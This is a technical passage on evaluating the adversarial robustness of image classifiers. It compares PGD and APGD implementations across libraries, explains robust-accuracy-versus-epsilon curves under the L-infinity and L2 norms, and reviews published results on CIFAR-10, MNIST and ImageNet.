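| | Library breaks it | Library fails |
|---|---|---|
| New code breaks it | 321 | 9 |
| New code fails | 4 | 666 |

The model keeps 67.0% accuracy under the new code's attack and 67.5% under the library's. Only the 13 images on which the attacks disagree help show which is stronger. The new code alone succeeds on 9 of them, and the library alone on 4. If the attacks were equally strong, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time. A split of 30 to 5 would be a reason to look for a bug. Comparing the two percentages as if they came from independent samples would be much less sensitive, because the standard error of their difference would be about 2.1 points, compared with about 0.4 for the paired comparison.

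In a SecML-Torch tutorial, three implementations of PGD give different results despite using the same ε, step size and number of steps. The tutorial runs SecML-Torch's own code, Foolbox and AdvLib on five CIFAR-10 images, without a random start. In the untargeted test, SecML-Torch's code and AdvLib fool the model on all five images and Foolbox on four. In the targeted test, the first two make the model assign all five images to the target class, but Foolbox does so for only one.

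Rounding could explain one image out of five, but not four. The tutorial gives no cause. Foolbox may have treated the step size of 0.02 as a fraction of ε, in which case ten steps would cover a distance of only 0.04, while the targeted attack's budget is 0.2. Printing the size of each perturbation would show whether it did. The tutorial's text also says that the untargeted attack takes ten steps, but its code sets five.

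### How AttackBench compares implementations

AttackBench (April 2024, revised May 2025) makes this kind of comparison on a large scale. It runs almost all of its 102 implementations with the library's default settings.

Cinà and colleagues enforce their limit of 2,000 passes per image without editing the attacks, by wrapping the model in code that counts the passes. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient. The wrapper also records the best adversarial image that passes through it. A library that returns its last iterate is therefore scored on its best one, so its score may overstate the results users get when they call it directly.

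Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD also need a search over ε. Under L-infinity, the search starts at 1/255. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has found one value that fails and one that succeeds, then bisects between them. The search takes ten steps, so PGD gets about 100 iterations at each budget.

The result for each image is the smallest perturbation that fooled the model, and together these give a curve of accuracy against ε. The score compares the area under that curve with the area for the best attack on each image:

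```
score = 100 × (C × E - area for this attack) / (C × E - area for the best attacks)
```

C is the clean accuracy, and E is the smallest budget at which the best attacks together break every image. Suppose C = 0.9 and E = 0.1, so C × E = 0.09. If the best attacks leave an area of 0.02, they remove 0.07. If this attack leaves 0.034, it removes 0.056, so its score is 100 × 0.056/0.07 = 80. An attack that matches the best on every image scores 100, and one that never succeeds within E should score 0.

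The score covers all budgets up to E, so it is not a robust accuracy. A gap of 20 points between two libraries doesn't mean that their accuracy at 8/255 differs by 20 points.

### The same attack in different libraries

AttackBench's CIFAR-10 models include the two that the program above compares, an undefended WideResNet-28-10 and the adversarially trained Wang model. In all five libraries that offer it, L-infinity FGSM scored 56.2 on the undefended model and 60.3 on the Wang model. FGSM has no step size, step count or random start by default, which leaves few ways for implementations to differ.

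PGD leaves more choices open, and its scores vary widely:

| PGD from | Undefended, L-infinity | Wang, L-infinity | Undefended, L2 | Wang, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.9 | 95.9 | 78.5 | 29.4 |
| Foolbox | 95.4 | 94.6 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| Torchattacks | 88.6 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| DeepRobust | 86.0 | 97.9 | 51.4 | 67.6 |
| ART | 77.4 | 96.8 | 96.1 | 93.3 |

No library is best in every column. AdvLib is best in the first column but worst in the fourth, while ART is worst in the first and best in the third.

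Default step sizes probably explain part of the difference under L-infinity. Torchattacks always steps by 2/255, while Foolbox's step shrinks with ε. On an undefended model, the search soon reaches budgets below 2/255, where Torchattacks' steps are too large for fine adjustments. The Wang model needs larger budgets, and Torchattacks scores slightly higher than Foolbox on it.

Other defaults matter as much. On ImageNet, the original code for APGD scored 39.1 under L-infinity and 36.2 under L2, against 97 and 95.9 for AdvLib's version. Cinà and colleagues found that the original uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio, a loss that does not change when all the logits grow or shrink by the same factor. On CIFAR-10, the two versions score about the same. Cinà and colleagues also trace ART's low score for APGD under L1 to its default of five random starts.

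None of these is a bug, since each attack does what its documentation describes, and a user can change the setting. If the gap closes when you set the norm, ε, α, number of steps, loss and starting point explicitly in both libraries, it came from the defaults. If it remains, one of the programs is wrong or does something that its settings don't show.

Some large gaps still need that test. ART's BIM scored 23.8 under L2 on the Wang model, while Foolbox's scored 95.3. ART's own PGD scored 93.3 there, although BIM and PGD should differ only in how they start. Cinà and colleagues don't explain the gap. ART's BIM may take L-infinity steps regardless of the norm the evaluator intends, which the two-pixel linear model would reveal. It is also unclear why AdvLib's L2 PGD needs much larger perturbations than the other libraries do. It isn't completely broken, since it eventually fools the Wang model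 on every image.

Cinà and colleagues found bugs that make some attacks crash. Torchattacks' DeepFool can crash on a batch because of an index error, and so can one of Foolbox's minimum-norm attacks. The original code for another attack crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point. These bugs are less dangerous than silent ones because an evaluator notices a crash. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues warn that libraries often rewrite attacks without validating them against the original code, which can weaken an attack without any visible error.

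### An attack that does nothing

The clearest silent failure in AttackBench is Torchattacks' version of APGD. On every CIFAR-10 model, under both norms, it used one forward pass and no backward pass per image, so it never computed a gradient. The table compares its L-infinity results with the clean error of the same models on RobustBench:

| Model | Forward passes | Backward passes | Reported success rate | Clean error |
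|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1 | 0 | 5.2% | 5.22% |
| Wang | 1 | 0 | 7.6% | 7.56% |

The "successes" are the images that the models misclassify without any attack. An evaluator who trusted this output would report 92.4% robust accuracy for the Wang model at 8/255, when its accuracy under AutoAttack is 67.31%. The accuracy curve would stay at 92.4% however large the budget.

The Torchattacks source code shows how this can happen. The function copies the input images, runs the model once to find which ones it classifies correctly, and then attacks those. If the attack never runs, the function returns the copies as its adversarial images. The reason the attack didn't run in the benchmark is unclear, but it probably involves batches, because with a batch size of one the same code used 782 backward passes per image and scored 98.5 on CIFAR-10, matching the original.

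The failure was not apparent from the benchmark's score. By its formula, an attack that changes nothing should score 0, yet these runs scored between 56 and 71. On the Wang model under L-infinity, the attack that did nothing scored 63.2, higher than FGSM, which scored 60.3 and fooled the model on 91.7% of images. The published scores must therefore treat unbroken images in a way the formula doesn't describe. They are reliable only for attacks with a success rate close to 100%, which any working attack should reach when ε has no limit. For example, DeepRobust's L2 PGD scored 67.6 on the Wang model, but that score is unreliable because the attack's success rate was 9.5%.

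An attack that returns its inputs also satisfies several of the tests in this section. Its perturbations are within every budget, its pixels are valid, and at ε = 0 it gives exactly the clean accuracy. Three further checks catch it:

```python
def check_alive(model, x, y, eps, p, **settings):
    """Use an undefended model and a budget that should break it."""
    x_adv = attack(model, x, y, eps, p, **settings)
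    with torch.no_grad():
        clean = model(x).argmax(dim=1) == y
        survived = clean & (model(x_adv).argmax(dim=1) == y)
    size = norms(x_adv - x, p).flatten()
    assert (size[clean] > 0).float().mean() > 0.99
    assert survived.sum() < clean.sum()
    assert survived.float().mean() < 0.05
```

The first assertion requires nearly every correctly classified image to change, and the second requires at least one prediction to flip. The third needs a model whose robust accuracy is already known. RobustBench's `Standard` model has 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 20 steps of PGD should come close to that. If accuracy under PGD is still 30%, the fault is almost certainly in the code or its settings, because this model has no defence that could explain it.

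## How robust accuracy falls with epsilon under the L-infinity norm

Once the code passes these checks, an evaluator can run it at many budgets and plot robust accuracy against ε. Cinà and colleagues call this plot a security evaluation curve. It starts at the model's clean accuracy, where ε is 0, and falls as the budget grows.

### What the curve contains

Every test image has a smallest L-infinity perturbation that makes the model wrong. Write r for its size, with r = 0 if the model is already wrong. The image is robust at a budget of ε exactly when r is greater than ε, so

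```
RA(ε) = share of test images with r > ε
```

True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. An image stops being robust once ε reaches r, the L-infinity size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it, and it remains non-robust at every larger ε.

Let r be the size of the smallest L-infinity perturbation that makes the model misclassify an image, with r = 0 if the model already misclassifies it. For five images with r values of 0, 2, 3, 5 and 12, in units of 1/255, robust accuracy starts at 80% and falls to 60% at ε = 2/255, 40% at 3/255, 20% at 5/255 and zero at 12/255. The curve drops below 50% at the median r, 3/255, and the area under it equals the average r, 4.4/255. Any successful perturbation an attack finds has size r or larger, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one at every budget.

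Accuracy at a single budget says little about the rest of the curve. Two models could both keep 50% accuracy at 8/255, while one falls to 40% at 10/255 and the other to 5%. Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, also points out that testing at the training budget is arbitrary for a model that never had adversarial training. Khoury instead compares models by the normalised area under the curve:

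```
NAUC = (area under the curve from 0 to ε_max) / ε_max
```

On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks scored between 0.02 and 0.06, depending on the training algorithm, and adversarially trained ones scored between 0.22 and 0.26. These scores are comparable only if ε_max is the same. On the five images above, the same model scores 0.37 with ε_max = 12/255 but 0.18 with 24/255.

### Choosing the budgets

The epsilon grid should include 0 and have the most points where accuracy falls fastest. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) has a good example of a dense grid, with FGSM and PGD results at 41 budgets on MNIST, from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01, and at 35 on CIFAR-10, from 0 to 17/255 in steps of half an intensity level.

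It takes less compute to start with a few budgets and add more where they are needed. If accuracy never rises with epsilon, and is 70% at 4/255 and 45% at 8/255, it must be between 45% and 70% at 6/255. That range is too wide to show where the fall happens, so 6/255 is worth testing. If the two values were 70% and 68%, testing another budget between them would add almost no information.

Showing how accuracy falls for an undefended model often requires budgets below 1/255. These budgets are valid in a program that works with decimal pixel values, but saving the images as ordinary eight-bit files rounds those values and alters the perturbations. If every change is smaller than half an intensity level, rounding restores the original image exactly.

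The attack must be able to use the whole budget at every ε on the grid. A fixed step size α can prevent this at large ε and leave the curve artificially flat. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* uses T steps of 2.5ε/T, so the attack can move up to 2.5ε in total. The comparison program's 20 steps of ε/8 cover the same distance. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* uses steps of ε/10, which cover 2ε in its 20-step test and 10ε in its 100-step test.

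Khoury tries several absolute step sizes instead. On CIFAR-10, these are 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255, each run for 20 steps with five restarts. An image counts as broken at a given budget if any of these attacks succeeds. This takes about three times as much computation, but the result depends less on one good choice of α.

### Carrying successes to larger budgets

If PGD breaks an image at 4/255 but fails at 8/255, the evaluator should still count the image as broken at 8/255, as `combined_curve` does.

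Some successful perturbations still work when scaled down to a smaller budget. Suppose PGD breaks an image at 8/255 with a perturbation δ. The evaluator can try 0.9δ, 0.8δ and so on, with only one forward pass per trial. If 0.8δ still fools the model, the image is broken from 6.4/255 upwards. The scaled image has valid pixel values because it lies on the line between two valid images. This can lower the measured curve between grid points without another full attack, although a new attack at 6.4/255 might lower it further.

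### Sampling error

If a model keeps accuracy p on N randomly chosen images, the standard error is

```
sqrt(p × (1 - p) / N)
```

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 for 10,000. At 90%, it is 0.9 and 0.3. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a result of 50% on 1,000 images is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47% to 53%.

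Using the same images at every budget gives a much more precise estimate of the curve's shape than of its height. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images are still classified correctly at 6/255 and 550 at 8/255. If the images are the same, and any image fooled at one budget counts as fooled at all larger ones, the 5-point drop comes from exactly 50 images and has a standard error of about 0.7 points. With a fresh sample of 1,000 images for each budget, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the measured curve could rise by chance.

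When the same images are used at every budget, the errors are correlated, because a sample with too many easy images raises most of the curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of error for the entire curve. It applies because the curve is one minus the cumulative distribution of the images' breaking points. With 95% confidence, the whole curve is within 4.3 percentage points of the one the same attack would produce on unlimited images if the sample has 1,000 images, and within 1.4 points if it has 10,000.

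These margins don't account for the weakness of the attack. Sampling error can make measured robust accuracy too high or too low, but a weak attack can only make it too high, and testing more images doesn't correct this.

### The early curves on ImageNet

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* includes one of the first such curves, for Inception v3 attacked on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with budgets from 2/255 to 128/255. Even at the smallest budgets, FGSM halved top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. It cut top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring, by about 40%. Both accuracies then stayed roughly constant until 32/255, before falling slowly to almost zero at 128/255.

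The standard error with 50,000 images is at most 0.22 points, so the FGSM plateau is not noise. BIM does more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48/255, so the plateau does not mean that an image classified correctly at 2/255 will probably be classified correctly at 32/255. An iterative attack aimed at the least likely class made the model misclassify most images even at fairly small budgets.

BIM stopped improving above 48/255. The paper gives no reason, but the attack's step count may be part of it. At budgets of 16/255 and above, BIM takes ε + 4 steps of one intensity level each, four more than a pixel needs to reach its limit. A wrong move uses up two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, so a pixel can make only two wrong moves and still reach its limit. That allowance stays the same as the number of steps grows from 20 at 16/255 to 132 at 128/255.

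The grid also skips the most important part of the curve, between zero and the first nonzero budget. FGSM had already removed half of the accuracy by that budget, and the results don't show whether most of the loss came at 0.5/255 or 1.5/255.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2017

Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 99.2% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. Their adversarially trained network kept more than 89% at the same budget, even under PGD with many steps and restarts.

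CIFAR-10 proved much harder. They trained a wide residual network against seven-step PGD at 8/255 and measured its accuracy under several attacks at the same budget:

| Attack | Accuracy | Loss from clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | – |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 31.2 points |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 37.3 points |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 41.5 points |

With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each figure is at most 0.5 points, so the differences are far too large to be due to chance. FGSM finds about three quarters of the errors that 20-step PGD finds. Thirty steps of PGD with a loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack left robust accuracy at 46.8%, close to the standard 20-step result.

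These figures depend on having gradients from the network under attack. When Mądry and colleagues computed FGSM images on a normally trained copy of the network instead, the adversarially trained one classified 85.6% of them correctly, almost as many as without an attack. Images from a separately trained robust copy reduced accuracy to 67.0%. A curve based on images computed on another network would show much higher accuracy than the white-box curve for the same model.

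### Around the training budget

Mądry and colleagues also attacked both robust networks at a range of budgets. Below the training budget, accuracy was at least as high as at the training budget. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so this result is mainly a sign that the attack worked consistently. The results at larger budgets are more informative, since the networks were not directly trained to resist attacks of that size.

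On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond an epsilon of 0.3. An evaluator who tested only at 0.3 would see a very robust model and miss the drop.

Such a sharp drop is possible on MNIST because most pixels are close to 0 or 1. A network could treat every value below about 0.3 as black and every value above about 0.7 as white. A perturbation of 0.3 would then have almost no effect, while a slightly larger one would cross these thresholds at every pixel. Colour photographs have pixel values across the whole range, so no threshold can remove the perturbation without also removing much of the picture. Mądry and colleagues describe a sharp drop only for MNIST.

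The choice of optimiser also affects the curve. At ε = 0.2, Khoury found that an ordinary MNIST network had 22% accuracy when trained with RMSprop and 7% when trained with Adam. Among adversarially trained networks at ε = 0.3, accuracy ranged from 83.5% with Adagrad to 91.5% with stochastic gradient descent. Differences of this size make it risky to credit a new defence with a gain of a few points if its developers also changed the optimiser.

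### Why FGSM falls behind PGD as the budget grows

FGSM maximises the linear approximation to the loss, which has an error that grows with the square of the budget. Let g be the gradient at the original image and let K be the largest absolute second derivative of the loss in any direction of L-infinity norm 1, at any point in the box. Ignoring the pixel range, Taylor's theorem gives

```
FGSM:             rise in loss ≥ ε‖g‖₁ - Kε²/2
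best in the box:  rise in loss ≤ ε‖g‖₁ + Kε²/2
gap between them:              ≤ Kε²
```

As a fraction of the linear gain ε‖g‖₁, the gap is at most Kε/‖g‖₁. Halving ε at least halves this bound, because K cannot be larger in a smaller box. ReLU networks have kinks instead of smooth curvature, but the same idea applies to how much the gradient changes within the box.

The two-pixel model from the section on BIM makes the effect visible. Both pixels start at 0.5, with changes a and b, and the margin is

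```
m(a, b) = 0.05 - 0.2a + 0.1b - 1.5ab
```

FGSM always moves to (ε, −ε). When ε is below 1/15 (about 0.067), the slopes keep the same signs throughout the box and FGSM finds the best perturbation. Above that threshold, the best perturbation is at (ε, ε).

| Budget ε | Margin after FGSM | Lowest margin in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
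| 0.20 | 0.050 | −0.030 |

An adversary can fool this model when ε is about 0.152 or higher. FGSM does not fool it at any budget up to 0.5, because the model's margin under FGSM never falls below 0.035.

Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. As the perturbations grew, they correlated less with the gradient at the original image, and some successful ones pointed partly against it. They found that the loss is often linear enough at small budgets for FGSM and PGD to produce similar images.

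*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares FGSM with seven-step PGD at a series of budgets, using the cosine of the angle between their perturbations, the ratio of the losses they reach and the ratio of the model's accuracies under them. By all three measures, the attacks agree closely at small ε and less as ε grows. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, the accuracy ratio for the same pair of attacks at ε = 8/255 is 50.0/56.1, or 0.89.

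The same 2025 paper finds a smaller gap when the two attacks are used to fine-tune two kinds of image transformer, Swin and ViT, at a budget of 8 intensity levels. Across its datasets, training with FGSM instead of PGD lowers robustness by an average of 1.39% for Swin and 1.85% for ViT, while clean accuracy is slightly higher. FGSM can therefore be a reasonable shortcut for this kind of training, even though it is a poor test of the finished model.

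A gap in loss doesn't always produce a gap in accuracy. At tiny budgets, the two accuracy curves are close partly because both attacks change few predictions. On an undefended model, the curves can also be close at very large budgets, where both attacks cause the model to misclassify nearly every image. The gap in accuracy is widest in between, at budgets where many images have an adversarial example that FGSM misses.

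There should be no gap between FGSM and PGD on a two-class linear model at any budget, and *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) confirms this for logistic regression at strengths up to 0.3. The AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, falls from 0.9040 to 0.7580, and the two attacks agree to four decimal places at every strength. The paper cautions that agreement between two attacks doesn't prove that either is optimal. This is true in general, but for an unclipped two-class linear model, Hölder's inequality proves that both are.

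Curves for defended models need more careful interpretation. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) tests defences that compress an image before classification, using FGSM, BIM and PGD at several budgets. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy under the effective defences hardly changes with ε. On 1,000 images from the full ImageNet, accuracy falls more noticeably as the budget grows under all three attacks, and the defences also lower accuracy more when there is no attack. The flatter Imagenette curves may reflect larger margins between classes, but an almost flat curve can also mean that the gradients are a poor guide to the defended model, which is a reason to try other attacks before believing the result.

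### Current results at the standard budgets

Leaderboards report only two points on each curve, clean accuracy and robust accuracy at one budget. The CIFAR-10 figures below come from RobustBench and the ImageNet figures from Croce and colleagues. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy any accepted evaluation has found, usually with AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
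|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues' training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarial training (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
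| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, adversarial training | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The MeanSparse model has the highest AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, at 75.28%. An additional attack adapted to the operator that MeanSparse adds to the network lowered this to 73.10%. With that accuracy, it ranks second, behind the same kind of network without the operator.

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is almost 30 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' model. Their model loses an average of 5.4 points of accuracy for each 1/255 of budget, while the leading one loses 2.5. The difference comes partly from better training, but the leading network is also much larger and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. At 8/255, it still misclassifies about a fifth of the images it gets right without an attack.

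The ordinary networks have zero accuracy at these budgets, so their curves must reach zero at smaller ones. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary WideResNet starts 7.6 points above Mądry and colleagues' model and ends 44 points below it, so the curves cross somewhere before 8/255. Which model is better therefore depends on how large a perturbation the user expects.

Small differences at the top of a leaderboard mean little. Croce and colleagues' example ImageNet evaluation uses 5,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points near 60% accuracy. The second-best ImageNet model has 59.56% robust accuracy, 0.12 points behind the leader, a difference of six images in a sample of that size. They also warn that even clean accuracy on ImageNet can vary slightly between software versions.

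### Where the curve has to end

No classifier can be usefully robust at an L-infinity budget of 0.5 on pixels in [0, 1]. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of the middle of the range:

```
|0.5 - xᵢ| ≤ 0.5    for every xᵢ in [0, 1]
```

When pixels are scaled to [0, 1], an adversary with an L-infinity budget of ε = 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey by setting every pixel to 0.5. The classifier gives this grey image a single label, which is wrong for every test image from another class. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, so robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is at most 10%, which is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the same class for every input.

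Budgets below 0.5 can also limit robust accuracy. If all the pixel values of a photograph lie between 0.2 and 0.8, a budget of 0.3 is enough to make it uniformly grey. If no pixel differs by more than 0.4 between two images from different classes, an adversary with a budget of 0.2 can turn both into their average, and the model must misclassify at least one of them. The usual budget of 8/255 is only about a sixteenth of the 0.5 needed to make every possible image grey, so the grey image does not prevent high robust accuracy at that budget.

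A budget of 0.5 is still useful for testing an attack. If PGD leaves 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this budget, the attack has failed, because changing every image to the same grey would leave at most 10%. The largest budget in the early ImageNet curves, 128/255, is just above 0.5. With 50 validation images in each of 1,000 classes, true robust accuracy there is at most 0.1%, even if an attack leaves more.

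## How robust accuracy falls with epsilon under the L2 norm, and how the two norms compare

An L2 curve plots robust accuracy against the Euclidean length of the perturbation. An L-infinity curve measures the perturbation differently, so comparing the two requires deciding which L2 budget corresponds to which L-infinity budget, and that depends on the model.

### How the two balls fit together

Suppose the largest change to any of an image's d pixel values is m. The L2 length is at least m, which happens when no other value changes, and at most m√d, which happens when every value changes by m:

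```
‖δ‖∞  ≤  ‖δ‖₂  ≤  √d × ‖δ‖∞
```

The L-infinity ball of radius ε therefore contains the L2 ball of radius ε and fits inside the L2 ball of radius ε√d. Robust accuracy cannot be higher for a larger ball, so

```
RA₂(ε√d)  ≤  RA∞(ε)  ≤  RA₂(ε)
```

At equal ε, any model's true L2 robust accuracy curve lies on or above its L-infinity curve. The gap can be large. An L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniformly grey, but doing that to a CIFAR-10 image can take an L2 budget of up to 27.7.

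| Budget | Spread evenly over all values | Spent on one value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | L2 length of 1.74 | L2 length of 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 per value | 127.5/255 |
| MNIST, L-infinity, 0.3 | L2 length of 8.4 | L2 length of 0.3 |
| MNIST, L2, 2.0 | 0.071 per value | the full range, for up to four pixels |

An evaluator who has run attacks under both norms can use each to tighten the other's curve. This function measures every successful perturbation both ways:

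```python
def both_sizes(model, x, y, x_adv):
    """Return the L-infinity and L2 sizes of the successful perturbations."""
    with torch.no_grad():
        wrong = model(x_adv).argmax(dim=1) != y
    delta = (x_adv - x)[wrong]
    return norms(delta, INF).flatten(), norms(delta, 2).flatten()
```

If an L-infinity attack fools the model with a perturbation of L2 length 1.6, that image is not robust at any L2 budget of 1.6 or more. If the attack leaves 67% accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, L2 robust accuracy at 1.74 is at most 67%. An L2 attack that leaves 75% accuracy at 1.74 has missed adversarial examples that the L-infinity attack found.

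### Matching the budgets

The standard budgets are good for ranking models under one norm, but not for comparing norms. On RobustBench, the L-infinity version of the Wang model loses 25.1 points of accuracy at 8/255, while the L2 version loses 11.5 points at 0.5, falling from 95.16% to 83.68%. The smaller loss doesn't show that L2 attacks are easier to resist, because the L-infinity budget allows perturbations about 3.5 times as long.

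A two-class linear model shows what an exchange rate would depend on. The worst L-infinity perturbation lowers its score by ε‖w‖₁ and the worst L2 perturbation lowers it by ε‖w‖₂, so the two budgets do equal damage when

```
L2 budget / L-infinity budget  =  ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂
```

This ratio is 1 if the model uses a single pixel value and √d, or about 55 on CIFAR-10, if all the weights have the same magnitude. The standard budgets, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity, have a ratio of about 16, so they would do equal damage to a model with weights of equal magnitude on about 254 of the 3,072 values and zero weight on the rest. If the weights followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the ratio would be about 44, and the L-infinity budget would do nearly three times as much damage as the L2 budget.

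Matching the L-infinity and L2 balls by volume doesn't require a model, and it pairs an L-infinity budget of 8/255 with an L2 budget of about 0.84. But two budgets with equal volume may not be equally hard to defend against, because an attack needs only one misclassified point, however little volume surrounds it.

Another option is to find the budgets at which one model has the same accuracy under both norms. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, report the median distance to an adversarial example, which is the budget that leaves 50% accuracy. They combine many attacks and keep the best result for each image:

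| MNIST model | Median, L-infinity | Accuracy at 0.3 | Median, L2 | Accuracy at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.08 | 0% | 1.1 | 8% |
| Network that first rounds pixels to 0 or 1 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.9 | 3% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 0.34 | 88% | 1.4 | 35% |
| ABS | 0.23 | 8% | 2.3 | 80% |
| Binary ABS | 0.44 | 77% | 1.3 | 39% |

ABS (analysis by synthesis), their own defence, learns a generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model explains the image best. Binary ABS rounds the pixels first.

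The ratio of the L2 median to the L-infinity median is 14 for the ordinary network, 10 for ABS, 4 for Mądry and colleagues' network and 3 for Binary ABS. No single factor converts between the two norms for all four models, even on one dataset.

Equal-accuracy budgets also can't show under which norm a model is stronger, since they are chosen to make its accuracy the same under both. They are more useful when compared with those of an undefended model. Budgets of 0.08 under L-infinity and 1.1 under L2 each roughly halve the ordinary network's accuracy. Relative to those budgets, L-infinity training raised the median by a factor of about 4.3 under L-infinity and 1.3 under L2, so by this measure the training helped much more under its own norm.

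Plotting accuracy against epsilon avoids having to choose a single budget. In the table, Mądry and colleagues' network beats Binary ABS at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, but Schott and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.35 would have reversed the order. The two models' L2 curves seem to cross too, because Mądry and colleagues' network has a slightly higher median adversarial distance but lower accuracy at 1.5.

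The ranking of models can also reverse between norms. Khoury trained ordinary MNIST networks with five optimisers and measured the normalised area under each robust accuracy curve. RMSprop had the largest L-infinity area (0.33) and tied for the smallest L2 area (0.41). Plain stochastic gradient descent did the opposite, with 0.22 and 0.49. On CIFAR-10, adding momentum gave the best L-infinity area and the worst L2 area. Only the rankings can be compared across norms, because the size of each area depends on where the evaluator ends the curve.

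L2 curves need care with step sizes. Khoury ran L2 PGD with a step size of 100,000 as well as with ordinary steps. After projection, a step that long lands on the surface of the ball in the direction of the current gradient, almost regardless of the earlier path. One extra run with such a step tests whether the ordinary steps were too small. Croce and Hein point out that PGD has to be rerun for each epsilon, while one run of their minimum-norm attack, FAB, gives robust accuracy at every epsilon.

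### The dispute over L2 robustness on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues attacked their L-infinity-trained networks with L2 PGD at a range of budgets. They reported that the MNIST network also resisted these attacks, with good accuracy even at ε = 4.5. That budget is enough to turn 20 black pixels completely white, and they noted that the perturbed digits could confuse people. High accuracy on such images is a reason to doubt that the attack was strong enough.

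Schott and colleagues tested the published network with other attacks, including the Boundary Attack. This attack starts from an image the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original, using only the predicted labels to keep it misclassified.

| L2 attack | Median distance | Accuracy at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FGM | fails at any size on most images | 96% |
| BIM | 4.8 | 88% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.4 | 37% |
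| Best of all attacks | 1.4 | 35% |

They read a median of more than 5 from Mądry and colleagues' plot, which is close to what their own BIM found. The original measurement was therefore probably correct for PGD, but PGD overestimated the network's robustness, since the true median is at most 1.4.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found the same pattern in networks they trained themselves. They measured accuracy on 1,000 MNIST digits at an L2 budget of 2, running PGD with 100 steps and 40 restarts:

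| Training | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary Attack | Best of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.0% | 10.4% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| Against L-infinity attacks, 0.3 | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Against L2 attacks, 2.0 | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

Judged by PGD alone, the network trained on L-infinity attacks resists L2 attacks better than the network trained on L2 attacks. Adding the Boundary Attack shows that the L-infinity network is barely better than an ordinary network. The Carlini–Wagner attack doesn't reveal this weakness because it also relies on gradients.

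The explanation lies in the first layer. Tramèr and Boneh found that almost all its filters have very small weights, except for three that act as thresholds:

```
output = max(0, c × (pixel - 0.3))     or     max(0, c × (pixel - 0.7))
```

Most MNIST pixels are 0. A threshold unit on such a pixel has zero output and zero slope until the pixel exceeds 0.3. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.3 can't exceed that threshold, so PGD searches a flat but smooth loss and finds a nearly worst-case perturbation. An L2 attack with a budget of 2 can raise 16 black pixels to 0.5 and switch their units on, but the gradient doesn't indicate which 16 to choose because all those units start with zero slope.

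A random start doesn't help, because an L2 perturbation of length 2 spread over 784 pixels changes a typical pixel by about 0.07, far below the threshold. The loss therefore changes in steps, like a staircase, and PGD stays on one step. The Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, so it isn't affected.

Although FAB uses gradients, Croce and Hein used it to break nearly all the images that PGD missed on a network of this kind. FAB jumps to the decision boundary estimated with a linear approximation, and these longer jumps probably move some pixels past the threshold.

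The L-infinity result still stands. Tramèr and Boneh consider it somewhat unfair to criticize the network for overfitting to L-infinity, since it does exactly what it was trained to do. The rounding network in the earlier table shows how specific to L-infinity robustness can be on MNIST. It matches Mądry and colleagues' median of 0.34 under L-infinity, but its L2 median is below the ordinary network's.

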